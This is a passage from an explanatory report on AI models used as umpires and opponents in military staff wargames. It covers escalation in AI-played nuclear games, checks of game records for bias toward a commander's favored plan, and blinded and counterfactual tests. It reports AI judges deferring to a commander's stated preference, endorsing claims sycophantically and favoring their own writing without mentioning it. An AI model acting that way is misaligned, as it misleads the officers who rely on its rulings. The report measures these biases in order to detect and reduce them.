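| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signaled restraint and then acted with restraint, and its opponents learned that they could safely push further. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline, and won most of them. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that the deadlines caused the change. But a staff that tested GPT-5.2 as an enemy in one scenario could have badly misjudged how it would act in the next.

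In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) changed the enemy's goal more directly. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons. The players started using nuclear weapons only when Red had the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

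League and Dawson suspect that the goal drives escalation, whereas Panda and Reddie point to training texts full of threats and deterrence theory. Both explanations could be partly right. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which is correct. League and Dawson's players also wrote their moves freely, while Payne's players chose from a menu. For a staff, the useful finding is that giving Red something to fight for apparently made it fight, while adding weapons to its arsenal did not.

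Lamparth and colleagues compared their simulated teams with 214 human experts, who played the same US-China game in 48 teams. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but were also more likely to hold fire until the Chinese fired first. Describing every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. These models are now old and played the American side, so the study is weak evidence about today's AI enemies. It still raises a doubt about Wolfe's suggestion to give the AI enemy a detailed psychological profile of its leader. A staff should check whether such a profile changes the enemy's moves or only its tone.

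### Why an aggressive enemy can still be weak

An aggressive enemy uses a lot of force, but it is still soft if that force doesn't stop the plan. In Payne's results, Claude made strategic nuclear threats more often than the other models and won the most games, so aggression often worked. But Gemini, the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, won the fewest.

At the bridge, an AI enemy might answer the first shots by rushing all its reserves to the bridge and counterattacking. Officers watching the game would see a fierce enemy. But the reserves had been guarding the road behind the bridge, so Plan A's chance of cutting that road rises from 80 to 90 percent. Plan B's chance of rushing the bridge falls from 80 to 70 percent:

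Plan A: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.37, or 37 percent

Plan B: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.36, or 36 percent

The enemy's aggression has put the commander's favorite ahead. A cooler enemy would have left a company on the road.

Language models seem prone to poor decisions when the odds are against them. In WARBENCH scenarios where one side outnumbered or outclassed the other by more than three to one, models often withdrew too early or launched attacks that couldn't work. Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.95 in evenly matched fights to 0.76 in these, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Three language models did the scoring, including Claude Opus 4.6 itself, so the exact figures may be unreliable. But the enemy in a staff wargame is often the weaker side, and either mistake can make the commander's plan look better than it is.

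### Making the enemy harder to beat

Using a separate model and conversation for red takes little work and is worth doing, because it keeps blue's reasoning and the commander's preference out of red's prompt. But it doesn't make red competent. In the IFPV test, Qwen wrote the plans and GLM-5 played the enemy, and the enemy was still extremely weak.

The intelligence staff could give the model playing red a separate account of red's forces, supplies, orders and habits. This should include forces that blue suspects but hasn't confirmed, such as rocket launchers. The staff can run the game with and without them and report both results. Intelligence officers also need to check the model's facts. In the George Mason game, the model offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. But the officers who supply the data and check the facts also wrote blue's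 estimate, so they may repeat its mistakes.

**An explicit aim** has some experimental support from League and Dawson. "Keep the bridge out of enemy hands until noon, when reserves arrive" gives red a purpose and a deadline, which "respond realistically to blue's moves" does not. To find the strongest play, the staff can tell red to defeat the plan, but the staff must then rule out moves that the real enemy couldn't or wouldn't make. A real enemy may also care more about saving its troops than about the bridge. It makes sense to play both versions, using the enemy's likely aim to estimate the plan's odds and the aim of defeating the plan to measure softness.

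Human specialists can notice a missing move because they know what the enemy has done before. The specialists on Russia saw at once that nobody was playing chicken. Panda and Reddie would rather have models help human players think through an enemy's options than replace those players. People can't play thousands of games overnight, but one specialist may find the rocket strike in an afternoon, and a single good move is enough to show that the AI enemy was weak. The staff then has to let that move stand, which the control group in Millennium Challenge did not do.

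**A stronger software opponent** can look for such moves at a scale no specialist could match. Huang and colleagues built theirs by training a small language model on records of simulated battles until it could predict where aircraft would go. Its average error was 0.18 units, compared with 0.95 for the best general model they tried. The training gave extra weight to the bombers, since they mattered most to the mission. At each moment *t*, the opponent then chooses

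action = the *a* with the highest P(*a* | everything that has happened up to *t*)

P is the probability that the trained model assigns to each action. The opponent was much tougher than GLM-5, but it makes the move with the highest P, which isn't necessarily the one that does the plan the most harm. The simulator also makes the attackers follow their plan exactly while the defenders react, so a plan that relies on adapting would look worse than it is.

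A true search would try many enemy moves and keep the most damaging. At the bridge, the staff could list 20 moves against Plan A and simulate each one 100 times. Even if none of the moves made any difference, chance would typically bring the lowest of the 20 success rates down to about 24 percent, and the staff would report 9 points of weakness that didn't exist. Simulating the most damaging move again with new random draws removes that error.

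The search can also miss anything the simulator leaves out, such as demolition charges on the bridge. The staff has to search equally hard against both plans, or it may find the enemy's counter only to Plan B.

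## Signs of a favored plan in ordinary wargame records

Replaying a wargame against a stronger enemy takes software and time that a brigade may not have. An auditor can look for favoritism with much less effort in the records the staff already kept. Finding out how the umpire would have ruled without knowing the commander's preference still requires a test, but the records can show whether that test is worth running.

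### What the staff writes down

Marine Corps University's *5-28 WG Worksheet* has space for each friendly action, enemy reaction and friendly counteraction under each plan, along with timing and the equipment needed. In the university's *5-45 WG Recording*, a training piece, a fictional commander tells the staff to record every result because they will need it to write orders.

Records kept for writing orders leave out much of what an auditor needs. The worksheet may show the battalion across the river by 3 a.m., but not the odds, the die roll, or whether somebody overruled the first result. Weuve and colleagues warn that undocumented interventions by umpires can distort how everyone later understands a game. An AI umpire makes better records possible because software can log every ruling with its inputs and reasons, as Epstein's does. The staff should also save every version of each plan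 and every prompt, with the time it was sent.

Changes made during play need their own entry in the game record. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) recalls watching a senior leader and a sponsor's representative force the director of a major game to change its design during play. Afterward, nobody could relate the information from before the change to what came after. He wants the game's report to record who asked for each change and its effect. With an AI umpire, adding a line to the prompt or switching to a newer model is such a change.

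The rejected plan may have the fewest records. *21st Century Operations and the Art of War Gaming* notes that older US doctrine expected a wargame to produce a full set of planning charts for every course of action, and argues that this isn't feasible above battalion level. If a headquarters completes the charts only for Plan A, an auditor has little to compare them with.

### Six signs

The table assumes that the commander favors Plan A. The counts in the examples after it are invented.

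| Sign | Record needed | Simple measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings depart from the rulebook in Plan A's favor | Each ruling beside the rulebook's result | Share of departures that help each plan | The rulebook leaves out something that helps Plan A |
| Close calls go Plan A's way | Die rolls and targets | Rolls that just succeeded against rolls that just failed | Luck, or a need to keep the exercise going |
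| The enemy never uses some known options against Plan A | Intelligence papers and the worksheet | Share of relevant options played against each plan | The staff ran out of time |
| Enemy losses or delays fall outside historical ranges | Rulings and figures from past battles | Share of results outside the range, for each plan | Surprise, or new weapons |
| Plan A's odds rise after the commander speaks | Timed prompts, plan versions and odds | Plan A's rise minus Plan B's | Someone improved Plan A |
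| Plan A's risk list omits risks that Plan B's includes | Risk assessments | Share of common risks listed for each plan | The staff already dealt with them |

**Departures from the rulebook** are easy to count if the software calculates the rulebook's result for every move. Suppose the umpire changed 20 results for Plan A, and 15 of the changes helped the plan. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, 15 or more would help about 2 percent of the time. But some umpires are generous or harsh with everyone. When Epstein let Claude Opus 5 adjust the rulebook's figures, 16 of the 19 outcomes it changed went against the player, although nobody had stated a preference.

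The auditor should therefore compare the two plans. If 10 of 20 changes helped Plan B, chance alone would produce a gap that large in Plan A's favor about one time in ten. That justifies collecting more rulings, but not accusing anyone. The auditor should also compare the final odds as well as the difficulty numbers. Epstein's four-model panel set an average difficulty of 5.9, against the rulebook's 9.3. That looks lenient, but the odds were almost the same once he included the rulebook's modifiers.

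**Close calls** are rolls that exactly reach the target or miss it by one. If the umpire sets the target before the roll, the two outcomes are equally likely, even when the umpire is generous. Suppose 10 of Plan A's 12 close calls succeeded. Luck would produce 10 or more successes only about 2 percent of the time, so the auditor should check whether the umpire could see the die before ruling, or whether somebody rolled again. An officer may have counted a near miss as a success so that the staff could rehearse the next step. This measure can't detect an umpire that raises Plan A's odds before each roll. If the game used no dice, the auditor has to judge from the written reasons which rulings were close, preferably with the results hidden.

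**Enemy options that nobody played** appear when the auditor compares the intelligence papers with the worksheet. The papers might list eight enemy responses relevant to each plan, while the red cell used six against Plan B and three against Plan A. According to the Marine Corps Association's *What if…?*, a wargame should help the staff identify and refine the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, so omitting either one matters more than omitting a minor raid.

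When a staff plays fewer enemy options against one plan, the reason is often a lack of time. The Army handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* reports that planning time is often extremely limited, in real operations and in training, and that units then often omit steps. If the staff spent the morning on Plan B and the last half hour on Plan A, that may explain why Plan A faced fewer options. Plan A still gets an easier test, and the staff can correct that by playing the missing options, which would also give a first measure of how lenient the red cell was. This check can't find options that the intelligence section never listed.

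**Enemy losses and delays** are harder to check because there may be no agreed range. When the Army's 2014 staff manual was current, the Dupuy Institute found no formal method in US doctrine for estimating combat power, even though such estimates strongly affect wargame results. An auditor who has to choose a range from past battles should do so before looking at the rulings. Comparing the same enemy under both plans may be simpler. If the enemy's reserves take six hours to react to Plan A and three to react to Plan B, on the same night and road, the umpire's reasons should explain the difference. The explanation could be surprise, which Plan A depends on.

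**A rise in the odds after the commander speaks** is the most direct sign. After the commander visits the staff, Plan A's odds might go from 33 to 41 percent while Plan B's go from 41 to 42, a gain seven points larger for Plan A. But the odds may have risen because the plan changed. The Marine Corps Association describes improving each plan as part of the wargame, and in Marine Corps University's *5-50 COA WG Brief* the commander approves changes to the plans and may give guidance for comparing them in the same meeting. The auditor should therefore look for rises that occurred when neither the plan's text nor the evidence changed. Even these can be luck, because a commander is more likely to defend a plan after an unusually bad run, and the next run would probably have been better anyway.

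Other text may have been added to the prompt along with the commander's remark. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 14 models endorsed claims they should have corrected or questioned. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate by about 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different person also raised it, while long passages of general analysis lowered it slightly. The study used invented people and everyday claims, so its figures don't transfer to war plans, but an auditor should check whether a biography of the general or an old chat was also added to the prompt.

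**Missing risks** are easiest to see among those that apply to both plans, such as rain, low ammunition and enemy reserves. Comparing the total number of risks would be unfair because Plan B may have more. Suppose ten risks are common to both plans, and the risk assessment lists nine of them for Plan B but only four of those nine for Plan A. The staff may have dealt with the other five during the wargame, but then a later version of Plan A should contain the fixes.

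Bhattacharjee and colleagues count omitting a relevant concern as a form of sycophancy. They used a language model to grade the answers, and it matched the majority of human graders on 92 percent of 299 examples. A similar grader could search a large set of planning papers for missing risks, although someone would have to test it on military plans first.

### When the commander and the tool agree

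Frequent agreement between the tool and the commander is not on the list of signs, because good commanders often favor the better plan and a good tool will too. Suppose each independently picks the better of two plans 70 percent of the time:

Both right: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

Both wrong: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

Agreement: 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, or 58 percent

Suppose a commander and an AI tool independently choose between two plans, and each picks the better one 70 percent of the time. They agree 58 percent of the time. Their agreement is useful because the plan they agree on is the better one 84 percent of the time (0.49 ÷ 0.58). If the tool simply copied the commander, they would always agree, and the plan would be the better one only 70 percent of the time.

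A tool that copied the commander in a quarter of its decisions and judged independently in the rest would agree with the commander 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent if it always judged independently. An auditor would need about 170 decisions for a good chance of detecting that difference. The auditor would also need to know how often the commander and the tool are right, because if each were right 90 percent of the time, they would agree in 82 percent of cases without any influence.

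In practice, they don't judge independently either, because both rely on the same intelligence estimate. If the estimate is wrong about the ford, both may pick the wrong plan. When each is right 70 percent of the time, honest agreement can range from 40 to 100 percent, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues got around a similar problem by labeling in advance which claims deserved agreement. An auditor can't label the better plan in advance, because the wargame was run to find out which plan is better.

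### Why the total can look normal

Suppose three umpires judge the same 100 moves from Plan A and 100 from Plan B, using the same die rolls:

| Umpire | Rulings changed | Plan A successes | Plan B successes | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | None | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Erratic but fair | 32 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Favors Plan A | 10 | 85 | 75 | 160 |

The erratic umpire changes 32 rulings, but the changes cancel out within each plan. The umpire that favors Plan A changes only ten, turning five of Plan A's failures into successes and five of Plan B's successes into failures. This puts Plan A's chance of success at 44 percent and Plan B's at 32 percent. The total number of successes is the same under all three umpires, and counting changed rulings makes the erratic umpire look worse than the biased one, so an auditor has to check which plan the changes help.

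The direction of an umpire's bias is harder to see when the umpire is also erratic. If we combined the changes in the last two rows, 26 would help Plan A's case and 16 would hurt it. A fair umpire would produce a split at least that favorable to Plan A about 8 percent of the time.

Results that all lean one way can also stop doing so when someone repeats the test. Every AI umpire that changed the count for Epstein's 15-ruling finding raised it at first. When he reran three of them, all three gave lower counts than before, and two returned to the rulebook's figure. Few games are large enough to settle such questions. League and Dawson write that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed did not adequately measure statistical significance, account for bias or run enough control games.

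### Checking forecasts against events

Few wargame forecasts are precise enough to score against real events. Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* (2022) describes a game that predicted Russia would run out of offensive strength in Ukraine by the end of the summer. It also predicted that Ukraine would lack the combat power to attack and drive Russia out of the occupied territories. That autumn, Ukraine attacked and retook large areas but did not drive Russia out, so the second prediction could be scored as wrong about the attack or right about the outcome.

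Plans also change once the fighting starts. Before Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, American and Ukrainian officers held eight major tabletop wargames, according to Euromaidan Press' *Why Ukraine's counteroffensive failed* (2023), a summary of Washington Post reporting. The plan was to reach the Sea of Azov, but after 100 days Ukrainian forces had advanced about 20 kilometers. The Spokesman-Review reports that the offensive started late, and that on its fourth day Ukraine's top commander gave up the massed armored assault his American counterparts had advised and sent soldiers forward on foot in small groups. The heavy losses of those four days count against the plan, but the small overall advance is not strong evidence that the wargames were too optimistic, because Ukraine followed a different plan for the remaining 96 days.

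Exercises can follow a plan more closely, but they also have umpires. At Millennium Challenge, the result depended on the same command that wanted its concept to succeed.

Even when the force carries out a plan exactly as written, the operation shows only how that plan turned out. If the brigade crosses at the ford, nobody finds out how the frontal attack would have gone. If the tool gives Plan A a 44 percent chance of success when the true figure is 33, the staff would need about 150 similar operations to have a good chance of detecting the error. Even then, they would know only that the tool overrated the plans the commander chose. It might have overrated the rejected plans just as much.

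Choosing the plan with the better forecast also makes an unbiased tool look biased. Suppose two plans each have a true 40 percent chance of success, and the tool's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. In three cases out of four, at least one estimate will be 50 percent, and the staff will choose a plan with that estimate. The chosen plan's forecast will average 45 percent, five points too high.

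The staff can learn more from forecasts that don't depend on the choice of plan, such as how fast the river will flow at midnight or how many boats will break down on the road. These forecasts show whether the tool's facts are sound, but not whether it treats both plans alike.

### Which signs justify a test

An unexplained rise in Plan A's odds after the commander speaks justifies a controlled test if the rise exceeds the umpire's ordinary variation and neither the plan nor the evidence has changed. Repeated departures from the rulebook also justify a test if they help Plan A clearly more often than Plan B. Risks missing from the assessment of Plan A justify one if they apply equally to both plans and nothing in Plan A deals with them.

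The staff can usually deal with the other signs with less effort than a test would take. It can play out the enemy options that the game left out, ask a specialist about an implausible delay, and hide the die roll from the umpire until the umpire has set the target. If Plan A still does surprisingly well, a test makes sense.

The auditor should decide beforehand how large each gap must be to count as a sign. If each of the six signs had a 5 percent chance of appearing by luck, and they appeared independently, at least one would appear in about 26 percent of audits of a fair umpire. Having a clerk relabel the plans X and Y also helps, because knowing which one the general prefers may influence how the auditor reads the file.

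These signs can't prove that the commander's preference changed the rulings, because the records don't include rulings by the same umpire on the same moves without that preference. Plan A's odds may have risen because the model deferred to the commander, because the commander mentioned a dry riverbed that nobody wrote down, or because a nervous captain reworded the question, which could still happen with a different model.

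## Blinded and counterfactual tests of an AI umpire

A staff can give an AI umpire the same move again in a new session without telling it which plan the commander prefers, whereas a human umpire who knows the preference can't forget it. Blinding withholds the preference from the start so that it can't affect the rulings. A counterfactual test adds the preference on purpose and measures how much the rulings change. A brigade that needs a fair answer by tomorrow mainly needs blinding, while a headquarters deciding whether to trust a tool also needs the counterfactual test.

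### What blinding achieves in medicine

A doctor who believes in a new drug may see more improvement in the patients who took it. In many medical trials, the people who assess the results are therefore not told which treatment each patient received.

In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 47 studies of how blinding affects trial results. Their best evidence comes from 83 trials that each allowed blinded and unblinded assessors to be compared. Unblinded assessors rated treatments more favorably, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.86. If blinded assessors found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20 percent, unblinded assessors would typically find a cut of about 31 percent. The difference in log-odds is 0.15, the same as the smallest shift in *BASIL*.

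The review's other evidence is weaker and less consistent. The one study that adjusted for other differences between trials found no exaggeration, and Pitre and colleagues call the overall effect modest.

Blinding may matter more when assessors have to use their judgment. A second review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, reports a negligible effect for objective and subjective outcomes combined, but a ratio of 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes. A shift that large would raise Plan A from 33 to 43 percent, past Plan B. However, the 0.64 figure comes from a single study, and Pitre and colleagues found much the same effect for subjective outcomes as for all outcomes. If the bias enters through judgment, blinding should help a free umpire more than a semi-rigid one.

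*Blinding in Clinical Trials* argues that once people know who received which treatment, no later analysis can reliably correct the resulting bias. A staff with an AI umpire is better placed than a medical researcher because it can discard the suspect rulings and collect new ones.

### Why an instruction to ignore the preference isn't enough

It would be easier to leave the general's preference in the prompt and tell the umpire to disregard it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tried instructions of this kind on GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 60 disputes, such as roommates quarreling over dirty dishes, and gave the models both people's accounts in full. They changed only the labels, so that each account was sometimes "my side" and sometimes "their side".

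Changing the labels moved GPT-4.1's verdicts by 9.3 in log-odds and Qwen's by 16.1. These figures are so large partly because the models had to answer in one word, and a model often puts nearly all its probability on a single next word. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it hadn't been told, still left a clear bias toward the user. Telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.9 against the user.

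A second experiment used yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without stating their race and gender. GPT-4.1's answers with these details differed by an average of 3.9 from its answers without them. When Christian and Mazor asked it to answer as if it had never known the details, the gap grew to 9.2. The gap was still about 7 when they later showed it, in the same conversation, a version without the details.

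Sending the redacted case to a fresh copy of the model, which had no earlier conversation to draw on, worked much better. In the disputes, the fresh copy received accounts from people labeled with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". The original model then received the fresh copy's verdict and usually adopted it, but GPT-4.1 did so more often when the verdict favored the user (83 percent) than when it didn't (76 percent). A staff should therefore record the blind umpire's odds without passing them back through a tool exposed to the commander's preference.

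Both models are old, so current ones may follow such instructions better. A fresh session is still safer, because text the model never receives can't affect its answer.

### A blinding procedure

At the bridge, the brigade could blind its umpire in six steps:

1. An officer who wrote neither plan holds the key. This officer gives the plans random letters, such as K and R, and keeps the list that shows which is which. "A" and "B" would suggest an order.
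2. The key holder puts both plans into the same form, with fields for units, tasks, times, places and supplies, and keeps them to about the same length.
3. The umpire receives the forms, the terrain, the forces on both sides, the desired end state and any constraints that bind both plans. It receives no opinions about the plans, no staff emails and no earlier conversations.
4. Each plan goes to a new session, in random order. If the umpire has to compare the plans directly, it does so in both orders.
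5. The software saves the umpire's odds and reasons before the key holder reveals the letters.
6. Nobody rewords a prompt after seeing a ruling unless both plans get the new wording and a new run.

Most of the brigade will already know which plan the general likes, but the procedure still works as long as the umpire receives only the forms and nobody can add remarks to them.

The red cell should be blinded in the same way. It should have its own session and learn about blue's plan only what the enemy's scouts and sensors would detect. A real enemy wouldn't know which plan the commander prefers, so withholding this doesn't make red less realistic. Red should also get the same number of turns against each plan. If officers play red, the intelligence section can write down the enemy's main responses before the commander speaks, or the brigade can borrow a red player from another unit.

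### How the preference leaks

Labeling plans with random letters hides their names, but the rest of the text may still show which plan the commander prefers. The clearest clue is often the amount of detail, since the staff has usually done the most work on the favored plan. Using the same template for every plan helps because it exposes gaps in the less developed plans, which the staff can then fill.

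The plans in a test should be equal in length, because length alone may sway an AI umpire. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 medical questions from practicing doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each. An answer twice as long as another tended to rank 1.3 places higher. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the longer ones may have been better.

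The same experiment shows that an answer's style can reveal which model wrote it. With the models' names hidden, each judge ranked its own answer an average of 1.2 places higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own almost three places higher. On a subset of 200 questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown, so hiding the names did not reduce it. If the general's staff wrote Plan A with the same model that umpires, relabeling it "K" won't stop the umpire from favoring its style.

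Removing the prose from plans might stop an AI umpire from favoring its own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose sets of story requirements from a shared list, which removed differences in writing style. When the models judged these sets blind, their preference for their own work disappeared. When the sets were labeled, the models scored those labeled as their own higher and those labeled as another model's lower, regardless of who had chosen them. A staff could copy this method by describing each plan with tasks from a fixed list, such as "cross", "seize" and "block". This would lose some of what makes a plan clever, so an officer should check that nothing important is missing.

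File names are easy to overlook. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to grade four of his own texts from 0 to 10. He changed only the file name, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Chen" or "Document_from_Claude", and collected 152 grades for each combination. The average effects were small, around 0.1 to 0.2 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's average grades for one text differed by 0.85 points between two file names.

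The direction of the effect also depended on the text. Gemini scored one text 0.24 points higher with the name "Chen" than with "Sergey" and another 0.35 points lower, and the average difference over all four texts was close to zero. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that names have almost no average effect on its umpire, even if "PlanA_general_edits_v7" changes the odds for this particular crossing. Popov had to put the file names into the prompt as text, and a small follow-up gave different results when the model opened an uploaded file, so the staff should test files the way it will send them.

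A plan's text, like its file name, can reveal its drafting history. *BiasScope* (2026), a study of how to detect biases in AI judges, lists "refinement-aware bias", in which a judge rates the same text differently after learning that it is an improved draft. A line such as "third revision, incorporating the commander's comments" reveals both that the plan was revised and why.

The statement of intent is the hardest to strip of the general's preferences, because the umpire needs part of it. "Hold the bridge intact by noon" is an end state, and "don't shell the town" is a constraint on both plans. "Avoid a frontal assault if you can" is a preference against Plan B. If the general had forbidden frontal attacks, the staff would have dropped Plan B before the wargame. While Plan B remains a candidate, the umpire can rule on whether its guns fall silent without seeing that preference.

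### Guessing the favored plan

The staff can check for leaks by giving the blinded forms to a separate model and asking it which plan the commander favors. If the model finds no clue, it should choose correctly between two plans half the time. In 40 pairs of plans, it would get 26 or more right by luck only about 4 percent of the time, so a score that high suggests a leak. Nobody appears to have published such a test on military plans.

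A lower score doesn't prove that the forms are free of clues. If small clues let the guesser get 60 percent right, the guesser would still score below 26 in about two tests out of three. The staff would need about 150 pairs of plans for an 80 percent chance of detecting clues that strong. A staff college might have that many, but a brigade doesn't.

The guesser can also beat chance without any leak, because commanders often favor the better plan and a good model may recognize it. A training exercise can separate the two explanations. The instructors toss a coin to choose one of two plans, tell the writers that the general favors it, and have them develop both. The coin toss is unrelated to the plans' original quality, so a guesser that beats chance must be picking up something the writers did after hearing about the preference.

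For a single pair of plans, the guesser's score means little, but its reasons may help. If it answers "K, because only K lists an alternate crossing site", the staff can add an alternate site to R and ask again. The guesser should be at least as capable as the umpire, and it makes sense to also try the umpire's own model in a separate session.

A leak doesn't always change the rulings. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, the sets of story requirements still contained detectable traces of the model that chose them, yet the judges showed no preference for their own. The staff has to measure the rulings to find out whether a clue affects them.

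### Five versions of the same case

In a counterfactual test, the umpire rules on the same moves, forces and die rolls several times, with only one sentence changed. The umpire's written reasons can't replace this test because they may leave out what influenced the ruling. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that AI judges favored answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person, another model or an unknown source, but rarely mentioned the attribution in their explanations.

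The five versions at the bridge could add these sentences:

- **No preference:** "The commander will review both plans on Thursday."
- **Commander favors A:** "The commander favors Plan K."
- **Commander favors B:** "The commander favors Plan R."
- **Outside officer favors A:** "A colonel from another brigade favors Plan K."
- **New fact:** "The commander reports that the enemy has posted guards at the ford."

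The first version includes a harmless sentence because adding any text can change a model's answer. The outside officer should have the commander's rank and have seen the same river. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) reports that AI reviewers rated papers by senior researchers higher than papers by undergraduates, so a lieutenant in that role would mix the effect of rank with the effect of being in command. All five prompts should include everything the commander has observed, except the new fact, so that the commander's preference adds little further evidence.

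The preference effect is the change in log-odds, as in *BASIL*, from the no-preference version to the version where the commander favors the plan. The other comparisons use the same measure.

| Comparison | What it isolates | What a sound umpire does |
|---|---|---|
| Commander favors A, against no preference | The commander's stated preference | Gives the same odds, within its usual variation |
| Commander favors A, against commander favors B | The direction of the preference | Gives the same odds |
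| Outside officer favors A, against no preference | Anyone's opinion | Moves little or not at all |
| Commander favors A, against outside officer favors A | The speaker's position as commander | Gives the same odds |
| New fact, against no preference | Response to evidence | Changes the odds of the steps that the fact affects |

Suppose the umpire gives these odds for the night crossing in Plan A and the rush on the bridge in Plan B. The numbers are invented, and the brackets show the change in log-odds from the first row.

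| Version | Crossing (Plan A) | Rush on the bridge (Plan B) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 80% | 80% |
| Commander favors A | 86% (+0.43) | 77% (−0.18) |
| Commander favors B | 78% (−0.12) | 84% (+0.27) |
| Outside officer favors A | 82% (+0.13) | 79% (−0.06) |
| Guards at the ford | 40% (−1.79) | 80% (0) |

The commander's preference raises the umpire's rating of the crossing by 0.43. Another colonel's opinion raises it by 0.13, so the remaining 0.30 comes from the preference being the commander's. The umpire also marks down Plan B, so the gap between the two steps widens by 0.61 in total.

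The last row checks for an umpire that ignores the guards as well as the preference, and this umpire passes. The staff often won't know exactly how far the odds should fall, but it can check that they fall for the crossing and don't change for the rush on the bridge.

The staff also has to keep everything else the same across the five versions. Epstein chose not to replay whole games, because after one changed ruling the players would have faced a different situation and made different moves. His umpires still received their own earlier rulings, which could differ between runs. A staff can remove that difference by giving every version the same written record of earlier turns. It should also run the versions in random order on the same day, because a supplier may update the model. Epstein's repeat runs came six weeks after the first ones, and he couldn't rule out an update in between.

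Running the no-preference version twice shows how much the umpire's rulings vary when the input is the same. The staff can then run a separate set of full games in which the umpire builds on its own rulings, to see whether a small early bias grows.

### SWAY, a published counterfactual test

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, published a test that closely resembles the comparison between "commander favors A" and "commander favors B". They added a sentence to each question that pushed the model toward an answer or away from it, such as "It's certainly A" or "It's certainly not A". The sentences contained no evidence. Their score is

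S = log₁₀(share choosing the answer when pushed toward it ÷ share choosing it when pushed away)

A score of 0 means the push made no difference, 0.3 means the model chose the answer twice as often when pushed toward it, and 1 means ten times as often.

They tested six models on three types of questions that had no agreed right answer, with 500 questions of each type. The table lists the models with the lowest and highest average scores.

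| Question | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Was this person in the wrong? | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.13 | Mistral Large 3, 0.52 |
| Which of two answers is better? | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 | Mistral Large 3, 1.35 |
| Yes-or-no debate questions | Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.06 | Gemma 3 4B, 0.66 |

Choosing the better of two answers is the closest of these tasks to comparing two plans, and it produced the largest effects. With an added sentence that began with "maybe", Claude Opus 4.6 chose answer A about 5 percent more often when pushed toward it than when pushed away from it. With "certainly", it chose A about 15 times as often when pushed toward it. A commander who voices a preference tentatively may therefore bias an AI umpire less than one who states it confidently.

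One wording inflates Mistral's average score of 1.35. With that wording, the model almost never chose A when pushed away from it, and dividing by a number so close to zero produced a score of 5.97. Without that wording, the average would be 0.93, which is still very high.

Bhalla and Gligorić also tried two remedies on the debate questions. Simply telling the models not to be sycophantic helped some, made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus disagree too much. The second remedy gave the models ten worked examples and had them consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought most scores close to zero. Llama's fell from 0.97 to 0.07 with moderately confident wording. But Claude Haiku, which already leaned against the user, leaned further. An umpire that overcorrected like this would underrate the commander's plan.

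The second remedy didn't stop Claude Sonnet, the only model checked, from using evidence. It answered yes to about 43 percent of the questions when given no added evidence, 57 to 59 percent when given evidence in favor, and 28 to 32 percent when given evidence against.

SWAY has two drawbacks for wargames. Its score doesn't include a neutral prompt, so it can't show whether praise for Plan A or criticism of it changed the umpire's answer. The score also compares probabilities, so its size depends on whether the researcher measures success or failure. If the crossing's chance of success rises from 80 to 86 percent, the score is 0.03 for success but 0.15 for failure, while the change in log-odds is 0.43 either way.

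### How many rulings the test needs

A staff that records only whether each move succeeds needs a lot of rulings. Each pair consists of the same move and die roll, ruled on once with the preference and once without. Most pairs will agree, and only those that disagree can show a tilt. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of pairs is about

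pairs = 7.85 × share of pairs that disagree ÷ shift²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance. For a shift of five percentage points:

If 15 percent of pairs disagree: 7.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² = 471, or about 470 pairs

If 7 percent disagree: 7.85 × 0.07 ÷ 0.05² = 220 pairs

In the first case, about 71 pairs would disagree, with roughly 47 favoring the commander's plan and 24 against it. In the second, only about 15 would disagree, but 13 of them would favor the plan, so the same shift is easier to see because there is less noise.

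The 15 percent is close to the noise floor that Epstein measured for free umpires. The 7 percent is a little above his figures for semi-rigid umpires, which allows for some changes caused by the preference itself. A cautious staff would allow for more disagreement, and if 20 percent of pairs disagreed, it would need about 630 pairs.

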